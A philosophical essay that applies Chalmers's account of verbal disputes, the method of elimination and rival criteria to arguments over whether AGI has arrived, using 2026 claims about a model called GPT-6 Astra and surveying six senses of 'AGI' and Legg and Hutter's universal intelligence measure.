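# Are disagreements about AGI and takeoff substantive or merely verbal?

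## What makes a dispute merely verbal

A verbal dispute arises because the parties disagree about what a word means, even though they agree about the things it describes. Philosophers have long suspected that many of their own disputes are verbal. Three disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) may be verbal too: whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived, what would count as superintelligence, and whether AI "takeoff" will be fast or slow.

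On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests to measure how far current AI is from AGI, published its own measurements in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a player must work out without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when the software around it preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With its reasoning preserved, and at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It expects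 a future AGI to solve the games with only its own notes, too. Brockman did not dispute the test. His post, reproduced in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, announced that ARC-AGI-3 "is now saturated".

AGI usually means AI as intelligent as a human. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability, though Fortune (2026), reporting from Davos in January, defined it as AI smarter than all humans combined. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, or the economic and social change that accompanies this transition.

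These glosses leave much unspecified. OpenAI has described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans", and Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, asked in reply which humans, and smarter at what. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Brockman offered no definition, and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in remarks that Siegler (2026) reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. So it isn't obvious whether Brockman and ARC Prize disagree about Astra or about what "AGI" means.

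### The man and the squirrel

The best-known example of a verbal dispute comes from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907), and David Chalmers's 2011 philosophy paper *Verbal Disputes* begins with it. A man walks quickly around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves with him, so that the two always face each other with the trunk between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes around the squirrel.

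James answered that it depends on what "going round" means. If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, then the south, then the west and back to the north, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, then behind it, then on its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. "Make the distinction," James wrote, "and there is no occasion for any farther dispute." Chalmers is not sure that either definition captures what people mean by "going round". His point is that the argument about the squirrel ends, or should end, once the parties settle what the phrase means.

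### Why "they mean different things" is too narrow

The squirrel case naturally generalises to disputes in which the two sides use one sentence, S, to make two claims. One party means *p* by S and asserts *p*, while the other means *q* by it and denies *q*. If asked, both would accept *p* and reject *q*, and nothing that either believes contradicts anything the other believes. Chalmers calls such disputes "narrowly verbal" and argues that this pattern leaves out cases that plainly count as merely verbal.

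He alters the story to show this. Suppose both people defer to their linguistic community about what "going round" means, much as most of us defer to chemists about what an acid is, and the community has only one meaning for the phrase, say the one about compass points. Then both people mean the same thing by S, and one asserts what the other denies. One of them is wrong, but only about what an English phrase means. They still agree on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, and their argument is as pointless as before.

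Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, discusses a more lifelike case from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Guido, a native German speaker, believes that the English "billion" means the same as the German *Billion*, which is a million million (10¹²) rather than a thousand million (10⁹). Fozzy, an American, remarks that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido says there are far fewer. Since Guido is speaking English and intends the word in its ordinary English sense, he has denied a true statement about the world's population. Yet if asked to write the population in digits, he and Fozzy would write the same number.

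Another simple proposal is that a dispute is verbal if S is equivalent by definition to one sentence for the first party and to another for the second, and they agree on the truth of both sentences. Chalmers accepts this as a good sign of a verbal dispute but not as a requirement, because people can quarrel over a word that neither can define. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists, against Linnaeus, that the whale is a fish, though he grants that it has lungs and warm blood. The two need not disagree about the whale's internal features, and their dispute can be verbal even if neither has a definition of "fish". So the argument over Astra can be verbal even though Brockman lacks a definition.

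Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence S as verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression T in S means, and this disagreement wholly explains their dispute over S.

- The meaning of T is not the list of things T applies to. Two jurors who disagree over whether the defendant is a murderer disagree about whom the word fits, but they can share its meaning perfectly well. In the same way, a disagreement over whether Astra is an AGI does not by itself show that the parties mean different things by "AGI".
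- "Accounts for" has to be stronger than "causes". A row about a word might leave two colleagues such enemies that they contradict each other about everything afterwards, and those later disputes would not be verbal. A rough check is to ask whether the disagreement over S would disappear if the parties came to agree on what T means.

Cohnitz objects that the account attributes beliefs about meaning, if only tacit ones, to every speaker. Such beliefs require their own concepts, and research suggests that children can use words competently before they can make judgements about them. If so, a small child could have a verbal dispute without having any belief about what the word means. Chalmers partly anticipated this objection, since the rough check does not require such beliefs and he presents the definition as a first approximation to a familiar phenomenon. The objection seems to matter little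 for adults arguing about AGI, most of whom have explicit opinions about the word.

A case that Timothy Williamson suggested to Chalmers is more awkward for the definition. Some logicians hold that for every statement, either it or its negation is true; others reject this, arguably because they understand "not" differently. If each side accepts that "not" could have either meaning, they can distinguish the two and end the dispute. But one side may think there is no such notion as the one the other side takes "not" to express. That looks like a disagreement about logic, so Chalmers suggests restricting the definition to disputes about how people actually use a word, not what it could mean.

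At least one dispute about AI may raise the same difficulty. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Distinguishing senses of "general intelligence" might end the argument if LeCun means only that "general" is a bad label for what human beings have, but it will not if he means that no such property exists.

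### Partly verbal, merely verbal, and verbal agreement

Many disputes are only partly verbal. In these, the parties take S to mean different things but also disagree, as a matter of fact or value, about at least one of those things. One example is the disagreement between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted the ARC-AGI-3 result as impressive but denied that it proved AGI, which may be only a difference over where to draw the line. But Marcus also expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", while Brockman told Stratechery, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that Astra's skill at operating ordinary software was "almost this universal connector". Those sound like different expectations about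 how the model will perform outside a test, which a shared definition would not reconcile but a few months of ordinary use might.

The dispute between Brockman and ARC Prize may also be partly verbal and partly substantive. ARC Prize pointed out that its games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The two sides could therefore agree on the scores and still disagree about what the games leave out.

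A verbal dispute is *merely* verbal when nothing important depends on how the parties use the word. Brockman came close to describing one when he told Stratechery that the system to cross most people's AGI threshold might be the model before Astra, Astra itself, or the next one. If two engineers knew everything about what those three models can do and still argued over which was the first AGI, their dispute would be merely verbal. Chalmers has a parallel case about height. Even if there were a sharp but unknowable line between people who are tall and people who are not, two people who knew a man's exact height and argued over whether he was tall would be arguing about a word. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would presumably also consider the engineers' dispute merely verbal. Asked on a podcast how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he said there wasn't any significance, as quoted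 in Information Age.

Cohnitz adds the condition that a merely verbal dispute must seem substantial to the people having it, because it comes from a failure of communication. "You cannot talk past one another and know it," he writes. Many arguments about AGI would fail this condition, since the parties know they are using different definitions. Sometimes they keep arguing because they have convictions about what the word *ought* to mean.

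Agreement can also be verbal. For Chalmers, this happens when two people accept the same sentence wholly or partly because they differ over the meaning of a word in it. Three days after Brockman's briefing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra, apparently agreeing with Brockman. But Huang had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" on Lex Fridman's podcast in March, in answer to Fridman's definition of it as an AI able to create a company worth a billion dollars. Fortune (2026) noted Huang's qualification that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable ("you didn't say forever"). OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A program that could launch one wildly popular app and do little else would meet Fridman's definition but not the charter's.

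This may not really be a case of verbal agreement. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man gave a definition with his September statement, so they may have had the same vague idea in mind.

### When the word itself matters

A verbal dispute can still matter. Chalmers's clearest examples are legal ones. Whether something counts as "marriage" or "murder" may be in some sense a question about a word, but the answer can change people's lives. Wording can matter in contracts too. In Monty Python's argument sketch, a customer who has paid for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he has received what he paid for depends on what "argument" means.

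"AGI" used to be a word of this sort, because an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made it a contractual trigger. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said, according to Siegler's excerpt, that the term no longer had that role and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". While the trigger stood, the same argument between the two engineers about the same three models would have been verbal but not *merely* verbal.

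Words that carry praise or alarm can matter even when no contract depends on them. Chalmers gives "torture" and "terrorism" as examples. A philosopher can distinguish several senses of each, but if the public comes to count an act as torture, public attitudes to it may change profoundly. "AGI" has some of this force. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman that it is a marketing term, but said OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Marcus asked whether Huang, whose company sells AI chips, had a financial incentive to declare that AGI had been achieved.

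The evidence that the word alone moves money is weak, though. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% after Huang's declaration in March and 2% on the first trading day after his September declaration. CoreWeave, a company closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15% that day, but the analyst Gil Luria attributed the gains among OpenAI's partners to Astra, which he said had made OpenAI's model the best available. If he is right, investors were reacting to what the system can do rather than to what it is called. OpenAI was still privately held, so its share price could not be used to test Walsh's claim.

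### Why the verdict depends on who is arguing

Whether a dispute over "Astra is AGI" is verbal depends on what the two parties otherwise agree about, so the question can't be answered for the sentence alone. Chalmers illustrates this with the sentence "The man goes around the squirrel." If two people agree on how the man and the animal moved, their dispute over the sentence is probably verbal. It is substantive if they agree that he went around some animal but disagree over whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. Chalmers also suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson, who take opposite sides on whether free will is compatible with determinism, have an underlying disagreement about moral responsibility. J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom also take opposite sides, but he suggests that they may agree about responsibility and differ only over how much of it the phrase "free will" requires.

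So any verdict on a dispute about AGI has to name the parties and say what else they believe, which public statements often leave out. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding". The standard was the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Over a weekend, Halperin had got an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to move some playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but it took three hours of what he called babysitting. His statement flatly contradicts Huang's statement in March. If Huang would concede that current models fall short of a well-educated adult, and Halperin would grant that they could build a billion-dollar company, their dispute is verbal. If Halperin doubts that they could, it is at least partly substantive. Luria, for one, called such a company "a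 hypothetical" until somebody builds it. Neither Huang nor Halperin seems to have commented on the other's standard. One way to find out would be to label the two standards AGI₁ and AGI₂ and ask both men whether current models meet each one.

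## How to test whether a dispute is verbal

Labelling Huang's and Halperin's standards AGI₁ and AGI₂ is a special case of what Chalmers calls the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still say what they disagree about. This way, they don't have to work out what each of them means by the word and compare. That can be difficult, because people often can't say what they mean by a word, and finding out what their community means by it may take empirical research.

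### Banning the word

Suppose two people disagree about whether a sentence S is true, and they suspect that a word in it, T, is causing the dispute. They can test this in four steps.

1. They ban T, together with any words that both of them accept as synonyms for it. They may not talk about the word "T" either.
2. They look for another sentence, S′, that they still disagree about, and not just because they understand it differently.
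3. They check that S′ is part of the original dispute, so that settling S′ would at least partly settle S.
4. If they suspect that S′ contains another contested word, they ban that word too and go back to step 2.

If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was probably not wholly verbal. If they find none, it probably was wholly verbal, unless the disputed word is so basic that no other words can replace it.

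One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to stop using the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Jurors who disagree over whether the defendant is a murderer can still disagree, without that word, over whether he held the knife, so their dispute isn't merely verbal. Chalmers contrasts this with the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet. Two astronomers who agree on Pluto's size, shape and orbit will struggle to find anything else about it to dispute without the word "planet".

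The astronomers might find something to dispute that isn't about Pluto. Perhaps one thinks astronomers should use words in whatever way best serves science, and the other thinks they should respect tradition. Resolving that disagreement could settle whether Pluto is a planet, but only by settling what "planet" ought to mean, so Chalmers doesn't count it as part of the original dispute. It is a real disagreement about terminology.

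Chalmers makes step 3 more exact with two conditions: if the parties came to agree that S′ is true, they would (if reasonable) agree that S is true, and if they came to agree that S′ is false, they would agree that S is false. A wholly verbal dispute can occasionally meet both. Suppose Jo says that Ann is rich, meaning that she has over a million pounds, and Mo denies it, meaning that she has less than ten million. They agree that she has about three million. But Jo thinks Ann once sold a company and would have almost nothing without the sale. Mo thinks there was no sale, and that with one she would have far more than ten million. If they came to agree about whether the sale happened (S′), they would also agree about whether Ann is "rich" (S).

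Chalmers, who describes the case abstractly, thinks such cases are uncommon because the parties must disagree both about the sale and about what it would show. He also thinks they do little harm, since the parties end up discussing something they really disagree about. Such cases may be more common in arguments about AI, where people often disagree both about a test result and about what it shows.

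### Free will with subscripts

Questions of the form "What is X?" are especially prone to verbal disputes. A quick way to check them is the subscript test, which Chalmers calls the "subscript gambit". The parties stop using the term X, define X₁ by one side's answer and X₂ by the other's, and ask whether they disagree about X₁ or X₂ in a way that bears on the original question.

His main example is free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including what people choose. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists think they couldn't. Suppose a compatibilist defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants (freedom₁), while an incompatibilist defines it as the ability to ultimately originate one's choices (freedom₂). They will probably agree that determinism leaves room for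 freedom₁ and rules out freedom₂. The remaining question is whether they disagree about anything else.

The incompatibilist and the compatibilist may still disagree after they distinguish the two senses of "freedom". The incompatibilist may say that nobody is morally responsible for anything without freedom₂, and the compatibilist may say that freedom₁ is enough. Or they may disagree over whether freedom₁ is the kind of freedom we truly value. Either disagreement is a residual dispute, which they can argue about instead of the word "freedom".

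But they may also find that they agree. Perhaps both think that freedom₁ brings a weaker kind of responsibility, that only freedom₂ could justify punishing people because they deserve it, and that freedom₁ is worth having though freedom₂ would be worth more. Chalmers writes in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress* that such a compatibilist and incompatibilist "don't really disagree". Another pair might still disagree about whether anyone in a deterministic world could have done otherwise. They would then have to check that they are using "could have" in the same sense.

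The subscript test requires a definition from each side. Brockman has offered none for AGI, so he and his critics would have to use the longer method and say, without using the term "AGI", what they think Astra can and can't do.

### Five possible results

| Result | What the parties find without the word | Example | What they can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly verbal | They agree about everything relevant. | Does the man go round the squirrel? | Distinguish the senses and move on, unless something important depends on the word. |
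| Partly verbal | They still disagree about something, but settling it would not end the argument unless they also distinguished the senses. | Two people define "free will" differently and also disagree over whether freedom₁ is enough for moral responsibility. | Distinguish the senses, then argue about the residual dispute. |
| Substantive | They still disagree, and what they disagree about accounts for the whole argument. | Is the defendant a murderer? | Argue about the residual dispute in plainer words. |
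| Over which meaning to adopt | They agree about the thing itself but want people to use the word differently. | Is Pluto a planet? | Argue openly about what the word should mean, and for what purpose. |
| Inexpressible in other words | They can state the disagreement only with the banned word or a near-synonym, yet it doesn't seem to be about the word. | Are mice conscious? | Lift the ban and argue about the original question. |

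To tell a partly verbal dispute from a substantive one, the parties have to find a residual dispute and then ask what disagreement would remain if they settled it. Huang and Halperin could agree on whether current models can build a billion-dollar company and still contradict each other about whether AGI has arrived.

A dispute over what a word should mean is verbal, but the parties may have good reason to pursue it. Philosophers call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation when the parties conduct it only by using the word in competing ways.

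### Knowing when to stop

The method looks circular because the parties must already be able to recognise a verbal dispute to confirm, in step 2, that their disagreement over S′ is not one. Chalmers concedes this, but he offers the method as a way of using clear cases to help decide unclear ones, not as a definition or a mechanical procedure. That seems a fair answer as long as the parties do reach a clear case. A dispute over whether the defendant held the knife is a clear case, but one over whether he was "responsible" for the death is less clear, and the jurors may need to ban that word as well.

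*Taboo Your Words*, a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), recommends much the same method but suggests a more definite place to stop. It names the method after a party game in which players describe something without using the obvious words. In its example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says the tree produces acoustic vibrations and Barry says it produces no auditory experiences, so they don't contradict each other. If they then argued about "acoustic vibrations", they could talk about pressure waves in a material medium, and if "wave" caused trouble, they could write down the wave equation.

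In another example, Albert thinks Socrates will die after drinking hemlock and Barry thinks he won't. Yudkowsky counts this disagreement as substantive because they expect to see different things, though they might not notice it if they both called Socrates "human". He guesses that if a group of futurists were asked whether artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate one another on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using the words "artificial intelligence", "computers" or "think", they might disagree. So the exercise can expose verbal agreement as well as verbal disputes.

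Banning a word achieves little if a more obscure phrase replaces it, as happened when readers tried the method in the comments below the post. One reader asked for an explanation of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that would be good for humanity, without the word "friendly". Another described it as a process that steers the universe towards "shared strong attractors in human high-level reflective aspiration". The first reader then asked for an explanation without those words either.

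Someone else pointed out that by "hemlock" Albert might mean the poisonous herb and Barry the conifer. Their dispute about Socrates would then be verbal after all, but they would discover this only if they thought of banning "hemlock". Neither version of the method includes a way to identify which word to suspect.

Yudkowsky also warns against inventing a new word to replace the old one, which the subscript test does. This difference is smaller than it looks, because "freedom₁" is only shorthand for a definition that the parties can write out. A more important difference is his focus on observations and mechanisms, which suits forecasts better than disagreements about values. For free will, he would ban "responsible" along with "choose", "act" and "decide", which removes the word Chalmers uses to state one of the substantive disputes. Two people who expect the same events can still disagree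 over whether anyone deserves punishment, and their disagreement will look verbal if they may describe only what they expect to observe and how it works.

### "But which one is really X?"

The parties might agree about everything to do with freedom₁ and freedom₂, yet insist that they still disagree about which of them is freedom. Chalmers asks what this remaining disagreement could be about. It may be about how their community uses the word "freedom", which linguists can investigate, or about which notion lies behind their own everyday thinking, which psychologists can investigate. The answers would not change which kinds of freedom are compatible with determinism, or whether freedom₁ is worth having.

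People can make something depend on the answer even when a dispute is verbal. Chalmers imagines a prize that pays out only if physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical, is physicalism₁ rather than physicalism₂. The old agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft did something similar with "AGI". But if everyone already agrees about physicalism₁ and physicalism₂, the judges can award the prize just by settling what "physicalism" means. A dispute over the exact position of a particle is normally just as pointless, but if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on that position, studying language would not help settle the dispute.

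Chalmers argues that a person who knows that Pluto is a planet₁ but not a planet₂, and knows how people use "planet", would gain no significant understanding from a further true belief about whether Pluto is a planet. He calls it "fetishistic" to value that belief just for being true. This seems right if the parties agree about everything else, but few people who argue about AGI do.

### Words for things not yet understood

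Many philosophers are externalists about meaning, who think a word's meaning can depend on facts its users don't know. The standard example is "water", which referred to H₂O before anyone knew chemistry, so people could use the word competently and still be wrong about what water was. If X is a word of this kind, answering "What is X?" seems to require a discovery, and dismissing a dispute about it as verbal would be a mistake.

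Sassarini (2025), in *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates*, extends this thought to standard examples of verbal disputes. In one, a fisherman and a biologist disagree, as Ishmael and Linnaeus did, over whether whales are fish, though both know that whales have lungs and warm blood. Sassarini argues that they may disagree about what it is to be a fish, rather than about the word "fish". The fisherman thinks that to be a fish is to be an aquatic vertebrate, and the biologist thinks it is to be a cold-blooded creature with gills.

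Sassarini uses a puzzle that Gottlob Frege published in 1892 to question whether the fisherman and the biologist already agree on all the relevant facts. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, the first as the evening star and the second as the morning star. Someone can believe that Hesperus is visible in the evening without seeming to believe the same of Phosphorus. Philosophers still disagree about how to describe what such a person believes, so it is not obvious that the fisherman and the biologist believe all the same things.

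Chalmers can grant much of this. Although Guido was wrong about what "billion" means in English, his dispute with Fozzy was still verbal. On Chalmers's view, someone who knows all the underlying facts can at worst fail to recognise one of them when it is put in particular words. This seems to fit the fisherman, who already knows about the lungs and the warm blood and would learn nothing more about whales. It fits the astronomical case less well, because people who learned that Hesperus is Phosphorus learned that the bright object in the evening sky was also the one in the morning sky. But they could have stated and argued about this discovery without using either name.

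Likewise, before modern chemistry, two people arguing over whether the liquid in a new spring was water could have asked whether it had the same inner composition as the liquid in the river. Neither would have known the answer, but they would have reached a substantive question by using the method of elimination. So externalism seems to be more a reason not to stop the method too early than a refutation of it. If general intelligence is a real property whose nature scientists have yet to discover, two people can agree on everything Astra has done and still disagree about a relevant fact.

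### When the words run out

If a language's only moral word were "good" and its speakers banned it, they could no longer state a moral disagreement, but they might still have one. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and thinks it occasionally happens in English too. Suppose a Kantian, who judges acts by whether they respect certain duties, disagrees about an act with a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results. They label their standards right₁ and right₂, and find that they disagree over which acts people *ought* to perform. But "ought" is nearly a synonym of "right". If they ban it and every other moral word, they may agree on all the remaining facts about the act and still seem to disagree about something.

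The same thing happens with the question of whether mice are conscious. Someone can replace "are conscious" with "have experiences", or ask whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but the question stays nearly the same.

Chalmers calls these bedrock disputes. They involve bedrock concepts, which are so basic that nobody can clarify a substantive dispute about them in more basic terms. His candidates include consciousness, the moral "ought", existence, negation and perhaps explanation. "Car" is not a bedrock concept, because two people who agree on every other fact about a vehicle can have only a verbal dispute about whether it is a car. Rudolf Carnap tried to dissolve several traditional philosophical problems, including the mind–body problem, by treating them as verbal. Chalmers thinks more philosophical disputes are substantive than Carnap did.

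Someone who is losing an argument can conveniently claim that the dispute is bedrock, and Chalmers has no foolproof way to check that claim. Two things count as evidence for it: a concept keeps appearing in analyses of other concepts while resisting analysis itself, and nobody can find a more basic disagreement underneath. Neither kind of evidence settles the hard cases. Daniel Dennett argued that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Chalmers thinks there is a further question. They therefore disagree over whether a dispute about mouse consciousness would be bedrock or verbal, and they can't settle that by banning more words.

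Cohnitz objects that the exception is too broad. Philosophers typically argue about fundamental questions in fundamental terms, so almost any argument about logic or existence could avoid being classed as verbal. He adapts an example from Chalmers in which humans and Martians look at two apples on a bare table. The humans count two objects. The Martians count three, because they count the pair as an object too. They could agree that there are two h-objects and three m-objects. But suppose that each species has its own primitive concept of existence and can't acquire the other's. The humans will then insist that there really are no m-objects, and new vocabulary won't resolve the dispute.

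Cohnitz thinks these humans and Martians are still talking past each other. He calls their dispute a deep conceptual disagreement, meaning that it isn't substantive, but it isn't merely verbal either, because distinguishing terms can't resolve it. He admits that these tests can't show which real disputes are like this, and that anyone who claims a dispute is one of them needs independent evidence. So a dispute in the last row of the table could be a deep conceptual disagreement, and the parties might have no way of telling.

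"AGI" is surely more like "car" than "ought". But if one party to a dispute thinks that an AGI must be conscious, the dispute could turn into a bedrock dispute once both parties stop using the term.

### Imagining two communities

Eli Hirsch's rival criterion counts a dispute as verbal when each side should grant that the other speaks truly in its own language. The parties don't have to find substitute words. In *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense* (2005), Hirsch describes disagreeing with an acquaintance who claimed that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. He imagines a community just like ours except that everyone talks as she does. The most sensible interpretation of their language is that "cup" means roughly any vessel designed for drinking, so "A glass is a cup" is true when they say it. Likewise, "A glass is not a cup" is true in a community where everyone talks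 like Hirsch. Imagining whole communities also lets Hirsch deal with Guido, because "billion" would mean a million million if everyone used it as Guido does.

Hirsch's test relies on the principle of charity: other things being equal, an interpreter should prefer a reading on which what people say is true or at least reasonable. Hirsch gives special weight to reports of what people perceive and to simple conceptual claims. He also considers what people would retract given more evidence, which he calls "charity to retraction". Suppose a friend says that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. The friend would withdraw the claim after seeing a few experiments, so an interpreter should not look for a language in which it is true, and the dispute is substantive. The same goes for someone who miscalculates that eighteen rows of seven coins make 146 coins but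 would change the answer after counting them.

Hirsch thinks most disputes outside philosophy are substantive by this standard. If two people disagree over whether extraterrestrial life exists, we have "not the faintest idea" how to interpret both as speaking truly.

The two approaches classify a case about lying differently. Sue says something false that she believes is true. A says she didn't lie. B says she did, because at that moment he thinks any false statement is a lie, though he would change his mind after a little reflection. Chalmers classifies the dispute as verbal because A and B agree about what Sue said and what she believed. He argues that Hirsch's criterion makes it substantive, and it does seem to, because a whole community of people like B would also change their minds on reflection, so an interpreter should take their first answer to be false even in their own language.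 Chalmers's classification seems more useful here, because A and B have nothing left to find out about Sue.

Charity may also misclassify disputes about bedrock concepts as verbal. Suppose one well-informed community says that only humans are conscious, and another says that flies are too. A charitable interpretation is that they mean different things by "conscious", but Chalmers points out that they may share the concept and simply disagree. On one reading of Ted Sider, given in *Ontological Disagreements, Reference, and Charity*, he would suspend charity altogether in disputes about what exists and focus on which words match the world's real divisions.

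Asking people what would make them withdraw their claim is still useful, especially when they can't define their terms. Their answers should be about the thing in dispute, not about how words are used. Marcus expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. If a year without such trouble would persuade him that Astra is an AGI, his denial rests largely on that expectation. If it wouldn't, he has something else in mind, and his critics should ask what it is.

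### Asking what a concept is for

Chalmers recommends replacing the question "What is X?" with the question of which roles we want X to play, such as what we want it to explain or justify. We can then look for things that play those roles. In the case of belief, one mental state might be good at explaining what people do, and another at explaining what they sincerely say. Once we know which state plays which role, not much depends on which of them is really belief. Chalmers expects that there will usually be several useful concepts close to one familiar word, and he thinks this is true of "gene", for example.

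Chalmers gives the same advice to philosophers who say they are investigating a thing itself and not our concept of it. Ruth Millikan, for example, presents her theory of meaning as an account of what meaning really is. Some critics object that a creature formed by accident in a swamp could speak meaningfully, though her theory implies it couldn't. Chalmers thinks she could avoid the objection by saying she cares only whether the property she describes can explain what people wanted meaning to explain, not what meaning "really is". Intuitions about the swamp creature would then be irrelevant, even if correct.

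Careful work on concepts can still be worthwhile. Mathematicians made progress by analysing the concept of a limit, for example. Chalmers thinks this was because limits had definite roles, such as characterising continuous functions and derivatives, and the mathematicians had to find out what could fill those roles.

People may want the concept of AGI to play different roles. One person may want it to help predict when machines could do most people's jobs, and another may want it to describe a scientific goal. There is no obvious reason why the same property should serve both. But a law or contract that uses a single word usually needs a single meaning for it, so its drafters can't settle for several concepts. People may also argue about the words they use to describe the roles. The remedy is to ban those words too, and in practice they are often less contested than the word that started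 the argument.

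## Artificial general intelligence: six senses of the term

Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg independently came up with the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which appeared in 2007. The book's definition dropped the comparison with the brain. It added "autonomous self-control" and the system's ability to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built.

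Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained how the term spread in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Some researchers thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks, such as chess for IBM's Deep Blue, and wanted a name for the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as pejorative because it implied that everyone else's aims were trivial. The original goal had included physical skills. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell says that definitions of AGI dropped physical skills once it became obvious how badly machines handled objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

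People who argue about AGI today mostly use the term in one of six senses.

| Sense | What it measures | Compared with | Is autonomy required? | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-goals | Success at achieving goals in every kind of environment | Nobody; the scale is absolute | Yes, the system chooses its own actions | Only as one kind of environment among many |
| AGI-breadth | The range of tasks a system can take on | Earlier, single-purpose AI | No | No |
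| AGI-level | Skill at a wide range of cognitive tasks | Adults who have the relevant skill | No, a separate scale covers it | It adds generality but isn't required |
| AGI-profile | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | No | No |
| AGI-learning | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Humans | No | No |
| AGI-work | Performance at economically valuable work | Humans who do the work | Yes | Unclear |

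### Achieving goals

AGI-goals comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter 2007). Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, looked for what they had in common, and concluded that an agent's intelligence is its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is a definition of intelligence, not of AGI, and it yields a score without a threshold for AGI. Anyone who wants a threshold has to choose one, such as the score of a typical adult.

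To make the definition exact, Legg and Hutter imagine an agent, π, that takes turns with an environment, μ. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the coins, and earns a reward if it guessed correctly. Almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern. The agent's universal intelligence is

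$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total can never exceed 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
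- $E$ is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

An environment with a 3-bit description would have a weight of 1/8, and one with a 13-bit description a weight of 1/8192, so an agent gains little by excelling only in complicated environments. The weights are meant to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

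*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A related worry is that the environments' weights depend on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter point out that a different computer changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But a change of ten bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a thousand.

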